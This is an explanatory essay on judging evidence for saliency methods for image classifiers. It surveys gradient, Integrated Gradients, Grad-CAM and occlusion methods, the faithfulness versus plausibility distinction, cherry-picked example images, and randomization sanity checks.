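# What counts as convincing evidence for a new saliency or explanation method

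## What is a saliency method, and what does a paper that proposes one claim?

A saliency method is a procedure for explaining a single prediction of an image classifier. It takes the classifier and one image and produces a saliency map, an array the size of the image that scores each pixel or region by its importance to the prediction. Software usually displays the map as a colour overlay, so many papers call it a heatmap; another name is "attribution map". Researchers use these maps to look for faults in a model, find biases it picked up from its training data, and give people some reason for a prediction.

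An image classifier is a function with learned weights. Its input is a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue values of every pixel, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. Its output is one number, called the class score or logit, for each class it can recognise, such as "goldfish" or "tiger cat". The class with the highest score is the prediction. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Many saliency methods use the score rather than the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the reason, which is that the probability of one class can rise just because the scores of the others fall. For example, if two classes have scores of 5 and 3, the first has a probability of 0.88. If the second score drops to 1, the first class's probability rises to 0.98, although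 its score is still 5.

### The methods that recur

The simplest method is the gradient. If S is the score of the class being explained, x is the image and xᵢ is one of the numbers in x, then the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which S changes when xᵢ alone changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues treated the network as roughly linear near the image, with these derivatives as its weights. They built the map from the absolute values |∂S/∂xᵢ|, keeping the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel. A single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives all the derivatives.

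Gradient maps tend to look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that this happens because the derivative varies sharply between images that look identical to people. To reduce the speckle, SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Using more than about 50 copies hardly changed the result.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. The method was originally meant to make the maps sharper, according to Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The multiplication also changes what the scores mean.

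All of these can miss a feature when the network saturates, that is, when a little more of the feature no longer changes the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, which they derived from a set of axioms, follows a straight line from a reference image x′, often black, to the real image x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance covered:

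(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

In the example, starting from 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the rest, so x receives 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. The reference image, which papers call the "baseline", supplies a replacement value for every pixel, and someone has to choose that image.

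*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes the backward pass. Many image networks contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at every ReLU that output zero for the image. Guided Backpropagation also blocks negative signals at the other ReLUs, so only positive contributions reach the pixels. The resulting map is not the gradient of the class score.

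Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids Aᵏ, 14 by 14 cells in some common networks. Each grid marks where some visual pattern occurs. The method weights each grid by αₖ, the average gradient of the score over that grid's cells, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero, which gives max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ). Enlarging the result to the size of the image produces a smooth blob. Multiplying the blob by a Guided Backpropagation map restores fine detail, and the combination is called Guided Grad-CAM.

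Masking methods need no access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slide a grey square across the image and record the probability of the correct class at each position. If the probability drops, the covered region mattered. The resulting map depends on the size of the square. Ancona and colleagues show an image for which the map focuses on the main subject only with larger squares. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replace the sliding square with many random masks M that each dim some parts of the image to black and leave others visible. The importance of pixel i is the average output over the masks that leave it visible, E[S(x ⊙ M) | M(i) = 1], where ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and S is here the class probability.

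### One small model, two rankings

These formulas can disagree even on a model as simple as f = 3a + b. When a = 1 and b = 4, the output is 7.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | a |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 1 | a |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 4 | b |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from a = 0, b = 0 | 3 | 4 | b |
| Occlusion, replacing one input at a time with 0 | 3 | 4 | b |
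| RISE, hiding each input half the time | 5 | 5.5 | b |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from a = 0, b = 3 | 3 | 1 | a |

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) notes that neither Guided Backpropagation nor Grad-CAM is defined for a linear model, so the table has no row for either.

Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. The gradient measures how much the output changes when an input is nudged. Adding 0.1 to a raises the output by 0.3, while adding 0.1 to b raises it by 0.1. Gradient times input measures how much of the output of 7 came from each input, and b supplied 4 of it. Ancona and colleagues make the same point with an investment example. Suppose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and an investor holds $100,000 of the first and $1,000 of the second. The next dollar should go into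 the second investment because it grows tenfold, even though the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

The replacement value is a further choice, as the bottom row of the table shows. Changing it from 0 to 3 for b reverses the Integrated Gradients ranking, because the scores now explain the difference from an input that already had b = 3. This choice also has visible effects in images. Smilkov and colleagues observed that if the software stores black as 0, gradient times input can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on the ball.

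Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and one-at-a-time occlusion always give the same scores on a linear model when the replacement values are zero. Real networks are not linear, and on them the scores differ. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a map must assign thousands of scores from one prediction, so infinitely many maps fit, and there is no agreed mathematical definition of importance for choosing among them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and ask authors to report their assumptions beside the map. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

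The methods may disagree this much because they measure different things, so the disagreement doesn't show that any of them is broken. But it does mean that a claim such as "the map shows what the network looks at" is too vague to test. An author has to say whether the map ranks pixels by the effect of a small change, by their share of the score relative to a stated replacement value, or by something else.

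### Faithful, plausible, useful

Papers that propose a saliency method tend to make three claims without distinguishing them. The first is faithfulness, meaning that the map reflects what the model used. The second is plausibility, meaning that the map matches what a person expects to see highlighted. The third is usefulness, meaning that the map helps someone do a task, such as catching wrong predictions or picking the better of two models.

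In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote about language, but their account of the first two properties also applies to images. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process, and they object that many authors never say which of the two they are testing. They worry that a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than a judge who receives no explanation.

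Chest X-rays provide a case where these properties do not occur together. Radiographs often carry a laterality marker, a small letter near the edge that marks left or right. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes an experiment that swapped these markers between images of patients with and without COVID-19. Giving a negative image the marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of disease, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so the models were relying partly on the marker, which has nothing to do with the lungs.

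Suppose one saliency map for such a model highlights the marker, and another highlights the lungs but not the marker. A radiologist would find the first map absurd, so it is implausible, but it is faithful on the point that matters most and would be very useful to a developer deciding whether to release the model. The second map looks medically sound, and would lead the same developer to release a model that may fail at another hospital. Petsiuk and colleagues raise a milder version of this problem for photographs. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a test that rewards maps for staying inside a box around the car will penalise a map that correctly includes the road.

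A saliency map can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the better-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights carry no information about which words the model used. The example is artificial, but any correlation between how sensible a map looks and how often the model is right will help users in the same way.

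A perfectly faithful explanation can still be useless. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation of a network would be its entire description, which nobody can read.

The same team made all three claims for Grad-CAM and its guided variant and, unusually, tested each one separately. For plausibility, they scored the maps against human-drawn boxes. For usefulness, they asked online workers to judge from the maps which of two networks was more reliable. For faithfulness, they measured the rank correlation between each method's maps and occlusion maps over 2,510 images. It was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These figures show that Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion somewhat more than its rivals did, which is a narrower claim than the team's conclusion that it was more faithful than all existing methods. The agreement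 was weak for every method, and occlusion is itself a saliency method whose result changes with the size of the square.

The SmoothGrad paper shows how easy it is to confuse claims of plausibility and faithfulness. Smilkov and colleagues judged maps by "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background, which is a criterion of plausibility. They also conjectured, with some supporting evidence, that the smoother maps might better reflect how the network classifies, which is a claim of faithfulness. A reader who remembers only the pictures will probably mistake this conjecture for an established finding.

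A claim of faithfulness also needs a scope. Jacovi and Goldberg expect critics to find a counterexample to every method, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They therefore ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. An experiment can support, for example, the claim that a method is faithful for one network on photographs of single objects.

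### Who has to take part in the test

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) starts from the rule that an evaluation should match the claimed contribution, and it distinguishes three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation has experts do the real task, for instance doctors making diagnoses, and compares how much the method helps them with how much explanations written by other people would. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed proxy for explanation quality, without human participants.

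The levels do not map one to one onto the three claims, because the task matters as much as the participants.

| Who takes part | Example of a test | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, real task | Radiologists diagnose with and without the map | Usefulness, for that task and those experts |
| Lay people, simplified task | Choose the better-looking of two maps | Plausibility |
| Lay people, simplified task | Predict the model's output, with and without the map | Usefulness for anticipating the model; indirect evidence of faithfulness |
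| Nobody | Compare the map with a human-drawn box | Plausibility |
| Nobody | Alter the model or the image and check the map against the result | Faithfulness, as far as the test is sound |

Comparing a saliency map with a box around the object still relies on a person's opinion of where the object is. The score can seem objective because a computer calculates it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim regard tests without people as most appropriate once human studies have validated the proxy measure. This is right for usefulness, which depends on people, but it is a poor guide to evaluating faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Approval of a saliency map from fifty radiologists would not show whether the marker in the corner of the image changed the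 prediction. Testing that requires swapping the marker and running the model again.

That helps researchers who propose a new and simple method, since they can rarely afford to hire fifty radiologists. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves allow tests without people when a method is not yet mature. These researchers can reasonably start with such tests and use the results to claim some degree of faithfulness, as long as they don't also promise better diagnoses.

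## What can example images show, and how do they mislead?

A paper that introduces a saliency method usually includes showcase images, which are example maps that the authors chose to illustrate it. One example might be a photograph of a bird beside a map in which the bird's outline is highlighted. A method can produce such an outline without using the classifier at all, but most readers will conclude from the map that the classifier recognised the bird by those pixels.

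### Edges without training

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, and it needs no training or classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs with the maps that common saliency methods produced for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Several of the maps looked very much like the edge drawings, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. The edge drawings also seemed to highlight relevant features, because a bird's outline is relevant to recognising a bird.

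To find out where the edges come from, the same team analysed a network small enough to work through by hand. It slides a single filter w, a 3 by 3 grid of weights, across a greyscale image x. At each position (i, j) it calculates a weighted sum of nine pixels, written (w∗x)ᵢⱼ, and passes the sum through a ReLU, written σ. The output adds up all the results:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ σ((w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

A ReLU has a slope of 1 when its input is positive ("on") and 0 when its input is negative ("off"). Let a be 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. Each pixel away from the border enters nine of the weighted sums, each time through a different weight, so its gradient is the total of the weights that lead to a ReLU that is on:

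∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, where k and m run from −1 to 1

The gradient therefore depends only on the filter and on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a flat region, all nine receive the same sum, so they are all on or all off, and every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient is different.

A single row of pixels can show the effect. Suppose the row steps from 1 to 5 and is flat on both sides of the step. For each pixel, the filter computes 0.4 times the pixel on its left, plus 0.5 times the pixel itself, minus 0.8 times the pixel on its right.

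| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.1 | 0.1 | −3.1 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU | on | on | off | off | on | on |
| Gradient | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In absolute value, the flat parts score 0.1 and the four pixels around the step score between 0.3 and 0.9. The network's weights are arbitrary rather than learned, but its gradient map still marks the edge.

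This doesn't happen with every filter. If all the weights are positive, every ReLU stays on for an ordinary image and the gradient map is flat. The derivation also covers only one layer, and Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. In the deep networks they tested, the plain gradient map did change when they randomised the weights. So edges in a gradient map need not come from anything the model learned, but the map may also contain information that does.

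### The photograph shows through the map

Gradient times input produces outlines for a simpler reason. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the digits are white on a black background stored as 0. Multiplying by the input therefore always leaves the map's background blank, and the shape of the digit appears whatever the gradient is. If 80% of the pixels are black, two maps made from unrelated gradients will match exactly on those pixels.

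To test how much the image itself shapes the product of image and gradient, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers. They multiplied one image by two independent sets of them and found that the image's structure dominated the result, especially when most of its pixels were zero. Photographs contain fewer zeros, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that a sharp black and white edge in a photograph can still create an edge in the product when the gradient has none. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when it starts from a black image, because it also multiplies by the pixel values.

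*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) argues against multiplying the saliency map by the input image because it "artificially enhances the visualization". That is a good reason to distrust the sharper picture, but not to drop the multiplication when the aim is to divide the class score among the pixels. Smilkov and colleagues printed their maps both with and without it, so readers can see how much of the outline came from the photograph.

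### The same scores in different colours

Authors also have to turn the scores into colours, and Smilkov and colleagues warn that this can greatly affect the impression a map gives. A few pixels often have far higher gradients than the rest, so the map may come out almost entirely black unless the software caps these values, for example at the 99th percentile.

Another choice is whether to keep the gradient's sign. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, possibly because the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a bright ball on a dark one. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, object that absolute values hide whether brightening a pixel would help or hurt the prediction. They also note that stretching signed values over a single brightness scale puts a gradient of zero in the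 middle, where it looks moderately important. They draw two maps instead, one for each sign.

Most software scales each map to its own maximum, so a map whose highest score is 0.1 gets as bright a red spot as one whose highest score is 10, even though its pixels mattered a hundred times less by the method's own measure. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends one scale for the whole set of images, fixed at the 99th percentile of all the scores. The popular "jet" colours run from blue through green to red. According to *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), they can interfere with the colours of the photograph, and the unimportant regions stay visible and can attract attention.

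Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, measured how much the way a saliency map is drawn affects people's judgement of it. They showed Grad-CAM maps to 90 people and asked whether each map captured an outlined object. A third saw heatmaps, a third contour lines, and a third masks that displayed only the pixels above a threshold. Each trial presented nine versions of one map that differed only in colour range or threshold, and participants selected all the versions they found acceptable.

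When a map barely overlapped the object, the drawing style made little difference. As the overlap grew, the number of accepted versions rose about twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. For one map of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another accepted three of the nine masks. People were also more willing to accept maps that spilled over the object than maps that covered too little of it, which probably favours methods that produce large, smooth blobs. An author can therefore make a map look more accurate, without changing its scores, by trying several colour ranges and printing the best one.

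### Which images, and who is looking

If a method gives a convincing map for one image in ten, anyone who looks through 100 images will find about ten, more than enough for a figure. Selecting them doesn't require dishonesty, since people naturally remember the examples that made them think the method worked.

Llorente and colleagues complain that well-known papers on saliency maps never explain how they selected their examples. This is a little unfair to the SmoothGrad paper. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and put more than 200 examples online. Their main comparison also includes three rows where SmoothGrad helped a lot and three where it helped little. But they don't say how they chose those six rows, and readers can't work it out from the printed figure.

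Checking for cherry-picking afterwards may not help much. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations that describe how an input would have to change for the model to decide differently. It finds that cherry-picking can look the same as ordinary variation, even to outsiders who know a lot about the procedure. Rerunning the stated procedure doesn't reveal which alternatives somebody left out. The paper concludes that constraints have to be in place before the explanations are generated. The same reasoning applies to saliency maps, where an author can choose among images, settings and colour scales.

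The viewer is another source of error. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, compare looking at visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in an inkblot. They add that edges attract human attention, so a map full of edges will tend to agree with human experience whether or not it reflects the model. When a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the classifier, the saliency method or the image, and a viewer can't tell which from the map alone.

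Example images can suggest a pattern that measurement does not confirm. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) watched saliency maps for a program playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Enemies seemed to light up more when they were close to the player, which suggested that the program had learned to attend to nearby threats. But across 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak for all five enemies, and for two of them it was positive, meaning saliency tended to rise with distance. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the effect on saliency was close to zero.

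Expertise doesn't necessarily protect against this. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of behavioural studies, cites work in which AI experts used saliency maps to look for bugs. After finding an apparent problem in a few examples, they stopped looking for other problems.

### How often pictures are the only evidence

The SmoothGrad paper relied on visual judgement and cited earlier papers as precedent. But the Grad-CAM team ran tests with bounding boxes and occlusion, so *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) overstates in claiming that none of the early saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, had a quantitative evaluation.

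In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) give the best figures on how common this is. They searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced a method for explaining a machine learning model. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look reasonable, while 58% included some quantitative evaluation. User studies appeared in 22%, sometimes alongside quantitative tests, and about a quarter of those studies involved domain experts. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

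These numbers cover explanations of every kind, including those for text and tables, so the rate for saliency methods alone could differ. The 58% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because in 73 papers the quantitative evaluation covered just one property. This was often what Nauta and colleagues call coherence, which measures plausibility by checking whether explanations agree with what people already believe. Estimates also depend heavily on which papers are in the sample. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that 0.7% of papers tested explanations with people, far below the 22% in the conference papers.

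A more recent survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, covers 617 papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The stated years are 2023 and 2024, but the results also include ICLR 2025. The team searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were mainly about explaining models and to answer 20 true-or-false questions about each paper's claims. The survey found that 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed a user study. Results for CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, were similar except that 19% claimed a user study.

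To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. There were 20 different questions, so they checked each one only about once, and none of the individual percentages has much direct support. The model also recorded only whether a paper claimed to test faithfulness, and wasn't instructed to judge whether the test was sound. The 56% is therefore probably best read as a sign that testing faithfulness has become normal. It can't be compared directly with the 58% from Nauta and colleagues, who counted quantitative tests of any property.

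Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods on already trained models. Asked why they chose a particular method, 53% said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% said it was popular, and 29% said it had rigorous research behind it (they could give several answers). To check whether explanations were correct, 44% compared them with expert knowledge and 35% used a quantitative metric. Five people (15%) did no check but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations, which is close to a definition of confirmation bias. The sample is small and mostly academic.

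### What pictures are good for

Example images are still worth printing because they are an easy way to come up with hypotheses. A developer who sees a map highlight the letter in the corner of an X-ray knows which part of the image to alter next. Despite their criticism, Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "essential for building understanding" and object only to leaving it unverified.

Example images can also expose gross failures. Successful examples can't prove that a method always separates the classes in an image, but one photograph of a cat and a dog with the same map for both is enough to refute that claim.

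An average score can hide patterns that are obvious in a figure. Smilkov and colleagues saw that Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps on some images but tended to fail on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. This matters to someone planning to use either method on, say, photographs of products against a white wall.

The value of example images as evidence depends heavily on how they were chosen. Llorente and colleagues picked correctly classified test images at random, printed two in the main text and put the rest in an appendix. This is much better than choosing by eye, but it leaves out wrong predictions, which are often the ones that most need explaining. They also acknowledge that their sharper maps don't prove their method is better, because a noisier map might be more faithful.

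A good figure would also include failures, chosen by a stated rule. It would show rival methods on the same images with the same colour rules, and add a control map, such as an edge drawing, that contains no information about the model. Leavitt and Morcos recommend this kind of comparison. They also suggest showing where each example falls in the distribution of the measured quantity, since a map at the 95th percentile of a score means something different from one at the median.

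They mainly recommend testing falsifiable hypotheses, which some possible result would contradict. Their examples are claims about individual neurons, progressing from one too vague to test to one that predicts a specific effect and includes a rival explanation. Saliency maps allow a similar progression. No result could contradict "The map shows what the network looks at." "The map will highlight the dog" could turn out false, but an edge detector might pass the same test. A stronger claim is about the classifier and compares the map with an edge detector that might do better: "Covering the highlighted area will lower the dog score more than covering an equal area marked by an edge detector, on most of 50 randomly drawn images."

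Such tests were rare in the papers on game-playing programs that Atrey and colleagues reviewed. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. They propose stating each claim in a fixed form: if these objects are salient, the program has learned this representation, which produces this behaviour. A researcher can then change the game and see whether the prediction holds.

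In the game Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. In a famous example, saliency maps for a program playing the game light up around the gap, which suggests that the program has learned to aim for it. If it has, the bright area should follow the gap when the wall moves sideways. Atrey and colleagues moved the wall, and then the ball and paddle as well, but the pattern did not carry over to the new position. This result is evidence against that explanation, though it doesn't show whether the map misrepresented the program or people misread an accurate map.

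## Does the map change when the model changes, and only then?

If a saliency map explains what a network learned, destroying that learning should change the map, whereas a drawing of the image's edges would stay the same. Adebayo and colleagues built two randomization tests on this idea. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on random labels.

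### How the two tests work

The weight test starts with a trained network and its maps for a set of images. The experimenter replaces the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and computes the maps again. The experimenter then randomises the layer below as well, and so on down to the input, until no learned weights are left. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. A variant of the test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, which shows which layers the map depends on. Neither version requires training, so the test takes little compute.

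The label test does require training. The experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7, and trains a new network of the same design on them. The labels are now unrelated to the pictures, so the network can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images, although the networks did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared the maps from these networks with those from a network trained on the true labels. They ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing.

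Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are, and the team used several. Rank correlation orders each map's pixels by score and compares the orders, giving 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The result depends on whether the scores keep their signs. Suppose three pixels score 3, −2 and 1 before randomization and −3, 2 and −1 after it. The rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values, which are identical, but −1 for the signed scores. If randomization instead flips signs haphazardly across thousands of pixels, the signed correlation is near 0.

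The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average level, contrast and pattern of two maps within small windows. A third measure, the histogram of gradients, counts the edge directions in each part of a map and correlates the counts from the two maps.

### Which methods passed

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods pass. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. For example, on an X-ray from a competition to predict children's ages from their bones, the Guided Backpropagation map for a trained network is virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights. To explain this, the team cites a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who argue that Guided Backpropagation partly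 reconstructs the input image.

Results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were mixed. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when computed on absolute values. When signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

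The label test gave similar results. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps did change in this test, but they still had positive scores over most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained visible.

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This is probably because Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs, whose parts look much alike within a small window. An author who reported only SSIM could have concluded that Grad-CAM's maps don't depend on the weights.

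### Signs and shared zeros

The mixed result for Integrated Gradients began as a dispute. An earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random networks give explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, defended the method in a reply that attributed the similarity to two choices in the analysis.

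One choice was to take absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the rank correlation on MNIST fell to 0 as the network became random. The other choice was to include the black background, which always scores exactly zero when the reference image is black. Two maps that share so many zeros will correlate strongly even if their remaining scores are unrelated. Sundararajan and Taly found a correlation above 0.8 for random scores when half the pixels were shared zeros. At 80%, roughly the share of black pixels in a typical MNIST image, the correlation would be about 0.98.

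With the black pixels excluded but absolute values still used, the correlation levelled off at about 0.4. It didn't fall further because multiplying by the pixel values generally gives brighter pixels larger scores, both before and after randomization. Multiplying an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave a correlation of 0.424. For this method, then, a total loss of information gives a correlation of about 0.4, and an author who expected zero would misread the result.

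Sundararajan and Taly also point out that the total of the scores in each map approached zero as the network became random. The usual display hides this change because it rescales the scores.

They add that they have not shown Integrated Gradients to be trustworthy, only that this evidence doesn't show it to be untrustworthy. That is a fair summary. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports the correlation both with and without signs, so the measurements no longer conflict. But most people look at a map rather than read its numbers. If the map shows absolute values, they see the version that hardly changes. An author should run the test on the scores in the form that users will see.

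### The choice of images and task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that on some tasks a correct map may change little when the model changes. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, and a correct map for it could look much like one for a trained network. They suspect the same of ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object. The similarity would then come from the task, not the saliency method.

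To check this, they designed tasks for which a trained and an untrained network should rely on different parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained two networks, one to identify the shape and the other the digit. They also placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair by the photograph that came from a chosen group of five classes.

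On all these tasks, Guided Backpropagation produced different maps for the trained and random networks. In the paired photographs, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for a network not trained on the pairs highlighted both pictures. Plain gradient maps behaved the same way, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

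Their evidence is weaker because it consists of example maps rather than similarity scores over many images. Still, the examples disprove the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps never depend on the weights. They don't show that the maps depend on the weights for ordinary photographs, where the maps looked the same for a network that recognised objects well and for one that recognised nothing. That remains a problem for anyone debugging a classifier of such photographs.

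### Noise gets the best score

If a low similarity is a pass, it's tempting to treat an even lower similarity as a better pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, explain why this is a mistake. For a window of map A and the same window of map B, SSIM is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

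In this formula, μ is the average score in the window, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance, which measures how far the two maps rise and fall together, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Suppose both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01. The right-hand factor is then 0.80 if the covariance is 0.8, and 0.005 if the covariance is 0. Random noise has zero covariance with any map, so noise alone brings SSIM close to zero, regardless of the network.

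Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with zero or positive covariance with the original, those with zero covariance have the lowest expected SSIM. They prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps, so switching to either measure doesn't solve the problem.

In the original experiments, Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of maps made of random numbers to check whether high similarity scores were meaningful. The average SSIM for one kind of noise was 0.0002, which suggests that they are. But it also means that a "method" that ignored the network and drew new random numbers each time would pass the weight test about as well as any method could.

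Real methods can benefit from the same effect. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise, according to earlier work that Binder and colleagues cite. When the model changes, a gradient map may therefore change a lot partly because it depends on the weights and partly because it is noisy, and a similarity score can't separate the two causes.

### Some of the map should survive

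Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower layers unchanged, and Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should reflect this. They write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones. If a pixel doesn't affect the output of φ, it doesn't affect the output of the network either, whatever random weights g contains. A faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more similar.

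They showed the effect on VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, by randomising everything above its 12th layer. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the neurons of the layer below and repeats this down to the pixels. In one photograph of a golf course, the ball, hole and flagstick stood out before and after the randomisation, while the grass stayed unimportant.

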